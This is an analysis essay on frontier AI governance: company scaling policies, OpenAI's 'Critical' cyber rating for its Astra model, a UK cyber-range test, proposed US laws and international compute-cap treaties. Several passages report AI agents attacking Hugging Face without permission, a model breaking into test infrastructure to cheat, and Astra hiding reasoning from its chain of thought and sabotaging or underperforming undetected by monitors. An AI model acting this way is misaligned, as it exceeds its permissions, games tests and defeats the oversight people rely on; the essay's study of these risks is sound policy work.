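Anthropic made a firmer promise in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's first policy, which required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further.

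Anthropic loosened parts of its safety policy in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for its next level, which no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Eight days after the May change, it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard.

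In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic adds that careful developers who stopped alone would lose their ability to do safety research.

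Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that the promise was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

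OpenAI's rules changed in a similar direction. Under its first framework, from December 2023, the company scored each model again after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second score was "Medium" or lower, and could develop one further only if the score was "High" or lower. The 2025 version replaced those scores with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributes this change to competitive pressure. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether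 other developers adopted similar ones.

Each of these clauses is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they let the least careful developer weaken everyone's rules. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals also requires strong evidence about those rivals' safeguards, which companies rarely have.

Anthropic continued to show restraint after dropping the promise. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and postponed its next training run in November. But rivals and the public can no longer predict when Anthropic would halt development, so its restraint gives other companies less reason to hold back.

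### OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks

The best test of an if-then rule so far came when an OpenAI model reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of the company's framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said this level sounded "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing that framework, OpenAI concluded that a model had reached this level.

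On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It had already paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the threshold caused only part of the delay.

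OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring safeguard for use during development, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Before the summer, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools.

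The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had taken control through 21 of 41 flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. While solving it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

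Astra's results were more mixed in tests by the security company Irregular. On challenges involving real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fail against some targets.

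OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, judging that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters and acts against suspicious accounts, which it needs to do because attackers can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past it at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the calculation leaves out the other safeguards, so it is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed.

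OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack systems on its own initiative. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure, as its agents had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests and Astra in none.

### What the British test added

When OpenAI released Astra, it had set the threshold, chosen the scale and judged the result itself. The Dukakis Institute, an American policy group, criticised this arrangement. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside check, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy that it had built with the security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate corporate, management and research sections and several layers of modern defences. Unlike AISI's earlier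 simulations, it had no planted route for the attacker to find.

The model began with no login details and had to take control of the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes put its true success rate under those conditions above about 78%. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

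The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and one important Windows defence was off. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

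These results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, since the models received only a goal and devised new methods to reach it. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI judged that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stronger protections.

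### A ceiling or a condition for going on

The Critical level set conditions for continuing development and release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached that level. Before confirming the rating, it also restarted its largest training run, which it had paused after the July incident. Because of the Critical level, OpenAI tightened its security, monitored more of its own work and limited who could use the strongest cyber abilities. A small group of organisations received the model first, and paying customers received it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI accepted that its restrictions would also block some legitimate work by defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

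The framework has no level above Critical. A model far more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra would face the same requirement as Astra, which is that OpenAI must judge its safeguards sufficient. Astra, which solved Zero Energy for less than half the cost, has already gone further under the framework. In August, OpenAI began rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the highest levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

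Anthropic was stricter with a weaker model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited access to it through Project Glasswing. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation, a 32-step attack on a poorly defended network. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision to limit access, the strictest release decision of the year, came from the company's own judgement.

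The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it could not keep the ability rare. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber abilities. Its later tests found a smaller gap, but they came too early to show how quickly open-weight developers could match Mythos. AISI now thinks open-weight models comparable to the Astra models in ability could appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

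### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, as well as a series of shared thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. These standards should leave room for different technical approaches, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. One reason OpenAI gives for common rules is that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

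Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Monitoring relies heavily on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and OpenAI's latest models have made this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when nobody told it to hide anything.

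A strict monitoring threshold might have stopped Astra, but OpenAI has not published one. Such a threshold could, for example, require monitors to catch at least 99% of the sabotage that testers tell a model to attempt. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 attempts with none missed by the monitors. Even then, a model might hide its best methods of evasion until after the test.

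The proposal also leaves the level of every later limit open. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, but perplexity gives no natural measure of how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of that time predicted text better than people. A limit relative to people would need other measures, such as how well human experts can check a model's work.

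OpenAI also names no one to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* makes this criticism and adds that the plan gives governments no specific role. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals meet similar standards. Without a verifier, it still wouldn't know under the agreement. A company that exceeded the limit would also gain an advantage over those that respected it, since there would be no penalty.

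### Amodei's principles for a law

In June, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed putting these decisions into law. It compared frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass technical inspections. Independent testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

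Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes regulating developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could fine them, forbid further releases, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations, such as an assessor's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

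In that version, the power to block a model would depend heavily on who assessed it, and developers would look for lenient assessors. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate assessors and assign the best ones at random. This would help if enough good assessors existed, but the company admits the field is immature.

Amodei goes further in his November essay. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he now wants companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wants safety standards that companies must meet before advancing further, and he would let the government block training as well as release. Together, these measures could enforce a conditional ceiling, since a developer that could not meet the standards would have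 to stay at its present level. Amodei has not said where the levels should be, and he still opposes a general pause.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would have much force. He points out that companies already test their models before release, and that a reluctant developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He also thinks companies have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, because it might expose valuable trade secrets. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both. Liability would give companies a reason to do more than the minimum, although it works poorly for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

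### What existing laws require

Existing laws use training compute to decide whom they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but may keep training and selling the model.

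California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Those that earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is little to companies raising tens of billions. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025 that prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

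A low compute threshold works better for triggering duties than for triggering a ban. GPT-4 probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a ban at the European threshold would have stopped a model that many people now consider harmless. A duty to test it would have been a much smaller burden. But California's threshold may already be too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. A company with even one model above the threshold is covered by the law, but some duties apply only to the models above it.

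European law allows a halt in particular cases. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree not to proceed with a model if they find its systemic risk unacceptable. They define "unacceptable" themselves, though the Commission can challenge their judgement.

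In May, OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. This separation makes some sense because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. It also means a company can weaken its main policy without necessarily breaking the law, if it still follows the version it published for regulators.

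### What Congress is considering

Three federal proposals would go beyond these duties, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | What would have happened with Astra |
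|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside checks on companies' own safety frameworks and emergency powers, but no binding federal safety standards | OpenAI could have released it unless the government intervened |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | OpenAI would have needed permission |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could have watched its development, and the government could have slowed it |

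Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. As amuseonx explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the July version would have required an annual audit of whether large developers followed their safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have needed a licensed private organisation to judge whether their frameworks were good enough. That would answer the complaint that OpenAI assesses itself, but each company would still write its own thresholds.

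The same opinion piece warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could act as a ban. If only three firms qualified and every appointment took nine months, a new company might run out of money while it waited. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models instead. A government agency would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their assessors, but could cause the same delays if Congress did not give it enough skilled staff.

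Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing a model until the government approved it. Because it would apply only at release, it would not restrict companies' internal research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing limits on the pace of improvement. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent pace of 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, frontier models would gain about 25 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

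## Treaties and bans that would prohibit training above a limit

The three federal proposals would leave officials to judge dangerous models one at a time. A ban on training above a limit gives them much less to judge, because a company that exceeds the limit has broken the rule however good its safeguards are. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the most detailed proposal of this kind, an international agreement. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which they think may take decades.

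### What the draft agreement would require

The United States and China would lead the agreement and make up its Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under the Council would organise inspections and oversee training. The size of a training run would determine what its developer may do.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
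| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company could train a model of that size again with permission. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 20 times the cap.

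To get permission, a developer would have to show all its training code and data to the technical body. The inspectors would work at the training site, and those from either country could refuse permission. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

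The separate limit on further training makes it harder for developers to keep improving existing frontier models. For a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is a thousandth of the original computation, which allows small adjustments but probably not a major upgrade. However, the draft sets these limits for each run, so a developer could improve an old model through many small runs that need no permission, unless inspectors add the runs together.

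Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move to shared sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have anything to register.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly because that many H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, which is correct under their assumptions. An H100 performs at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. At 50% utilisation, or half that speed, 16 chips perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. They would take twice as long in the 16-bit format. Reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would take two years even in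 FP8, so small unregistered clusters are a poor way to break the main prohibition.

The same 16 chips would be better suited to breaking the rule on older models, because they would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days and the weights of many older models are already public. The largest of these models would barely fit in the chips' combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, so they would be hard to train this way, but smaller ones would fit easily.

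The draft also restricts research on better training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten any of the limits, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a permanent change. This veto would prevent either government from loosening the cap on its own, but it would also let either one stop the cap from being lowered as training methods improve.

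### Why the cap lies below the models of 2025

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a cap they expect to be safe. They reasoned that a cap set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Governments can raise a low cap later but may be unable to recall a dangerous model.

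The margin also has to allow for any better methods that appear before a treaty takes effect. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outperformed the original GPT-4 using about a seventh of the training compute.

A low cap would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than it might seem to, because existing models would stay in use. But the case for leaving them in use has weakened. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer simply by running. METR has since found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so governments that adopted the draft now would probably have to monitor what companies used their existing models for, which is much more intrusive than counting operations.

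### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

Other proposals would allow far larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that give figures.

| Proposal | Training limit | Licence, approval or reporting from | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
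| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | Not specified | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s when running a model |

The second row is less certain than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as the limit for a ban, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. The paper proposes that an expert panel revise the figure whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before.

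Scher and colleagues and Aguirre propose such different caps mainly because the caps serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to halt all progress towards superintelligence, and they rely mostly on their cap to do it. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre uses the cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He set it above any model trained by early 2025, and he concedes that a cap this high would probably not prevent a disruptive or acutely dangerous AGI. To prevent such an AGI, he relies on licences and on strict liability, under which developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. In some cases, developers' executives could also face criminal charges.

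Aguirre proposes limiting how fast a finished AI system may run, because a system that thinks much faster than people can be dangerous even if it was trained with modest computing power. The limit would be 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the combined top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The draft agreement has no such limit.

*A Narrow Path* combines a high cap with much more central control. Aguirre describes it as sending all frontier development through a single international body. He endorses that plan too, but thinks it would need more political will than his own plan would.

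The largest training runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's cap would allow runs ten times larger, while the draft agreement would limit them to a hundredth of their present size. That thousandfold difference in training compute equals a little over six years of progress if methods become three times as efficient each year, or three years if they become ten times as efficient.

### Finding the chips

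An agreement between rivals does little if neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden existing chips, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

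Finding old chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to known companies too, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites that are easy to see, accounts for 15% of the chips.

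Satellites can help find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller data centres are hard to identify because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

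The table combines these findings with the time each site would need to break a cap, using FP8 and 50% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy it is to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Usually visible if nobody has tried to hide it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment resembles a hospital's |
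| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A lower cap leaves a wider margin below the danger level, but it is much harder to enforce. If satellites found every site with at least 10,000 H100s, someone using a smaller, hidden site would need more than three years to break Aguirre's cap. They could break the cap in the draft agreement in under two weeks with 1,000 chips.

These times assume that each site works alone, but several hidden sites could train one model together. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would add sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Even so, their timetable allows up to two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the agreement's text gives governments 120 days.

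Hidden chips should become less of a problem over time if inspectors track all new ones, because AI chips typically last only a few years. But better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

The draft would also let the United States and China each veto inspections of its own territory, a weakness that better satellites would not fix. A country may request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the suspected country must then open it within 24 hours, but the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but neither could force the other to open a site.

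### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at a registered site would mainly need to tell training from inference. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so connecting the chips with slow cables could rule out large training runs. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, they could switch the chips off.

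Because of that last option, Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitored sites a manageable problem. Relying on it would be expensive, though, because the same chips would be running existing models.

Connecting chips with slow cables is already becoming a less dependable way to prevent training while allowing inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to Google DeepMind research in which scattered chips trained a model about as well as usual while exchanging roughly a hundredth of the usual data. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of the training run attempting tasks, which is inference.

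Chips with built-in monitoring would reduce the need for inspectors, but people disagree about how soon they could work. Aguirre believes today's AI chips contain the security features needed for a first version. For example, a chip's response time to a signal could show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Scher and colleagues think a government could probably defeat the protections in current chips, and they expect reliable protections to take another two to five years. Aguirre's version may be good enough to supervise companies, but an agreement between the United States and China has to withstand tampering by governments, so it would have to start with on-site inspectors.

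### How an agreement would end

A ban is easier to accept if governments know what would end it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as years of success in solving alignment problems and wide agreement among experts that the methods work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none stated particular conditions that would end the treaty entirely. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

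| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | No end date | Five years |
| If governments cannot agree on when to relax it | It continues | They extend it by two years or let it end |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Leaving country's chips | It gives up or disables all its large clusters | No special rule |

Finke would use the five years to set up an organisation that proposes conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and they would be difficult to write. In one test Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had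 counted as proof of safety under a treaty, the cap would have been relaxed too early.

The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. AI companies could prepare during those years. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either of the two leading countries could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed. People who think ending the ban too early is far worse than ending it too late will prefer the Scher draft, but governments are more likely to sign Finke's plan.

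Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to respond. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the duty to give up chips matters more than the length of the notice. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, about as large as any today, in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or keeping the chips in a third country, but leave them out of the draft.

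Past withdrawals from arms treaties give some reason for concern. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. Both treaties allowed a country to leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the draft agreement sets the same condition. A rival's secret AI project would certainly meet that condition, and a government could claim that merely suspecting one did too.

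### Bills to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders also renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

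The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office describes a new agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. People who tried to break or circumvent the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a forced and permanent end to the business. The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

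The bill has very little chance of becoming law soon. President Trump refuses to slow AI development, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A September bill in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would also ban superintelligence. A ban in one country would have a limited effect, because developers can usually avoid it by moving. The British bill would face this problem more than the American one, since most of the leading developers are in the United States.

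### Whether the law can define superintelligence

A criminal law has to define clearly what it forbids. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence in their introduction as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. If a court read that definition strictly, a developer could escape it by showing that its model was still poor at one task. The more common wording, "nearly all" tasks, avoids this problem but requires someone to decide which tasks count and how many failures are too many. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended network but still get stuck on a question about file names, so whether a model met the definition would depend heavily on which tasks were chosen.

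The draft agreement defines it differently, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes the danger precisely, but nobody could safely test for it, because clear proof would come too late. The American bill's provision for destroying a superintelligence has the same problem, since people could not reliably destroy the kind of system its sponsors fear most.

The draft would create a legal presumption that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. Prosecutors would then have to prove only how much computation the developer used. But the law would also cover people whose large models were harmless.

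A national law could instead prohibit particular abilities, and the two examples in the summary of Sanders's bill are easier to test for than superintelligence. But banning them would also cover systems far less capable than superintelligence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission in July, so the ban, read strictly, would already apply to existing models. Developers would then have to remove the ability to attack computers from models that defenders use to find flaws, and no known method of removal is fully reliable. A compute limit is a cruder measure of danger, but developers can tell in advance whether they will exceed it.

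### Surveillance and power

Critics fear that a ban would give governments too much power over computing. Aguirre replies that his proposed ban would affect only a handful of large companies, and that monitors could count operations without seeing anyone's data or models. That is a fair answer for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but the draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. Under it, inspectors would see training data, governments would track chip sales, and officials could interview AI researchers and monitor where they work.

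Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who think it is distant or impossible would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen soon, if at all.

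The draft gives less attention to the concentration of power among countries. An Indian or French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and makes the agreement easier to adjust. The arrangement also gives every other country a reason to stay out of the agreement.

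The draft's research rules would restrict speech as well as laboratory work, because governments would have to prevent people from publishing or teaching prohibited methods. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The law's constitutionality remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

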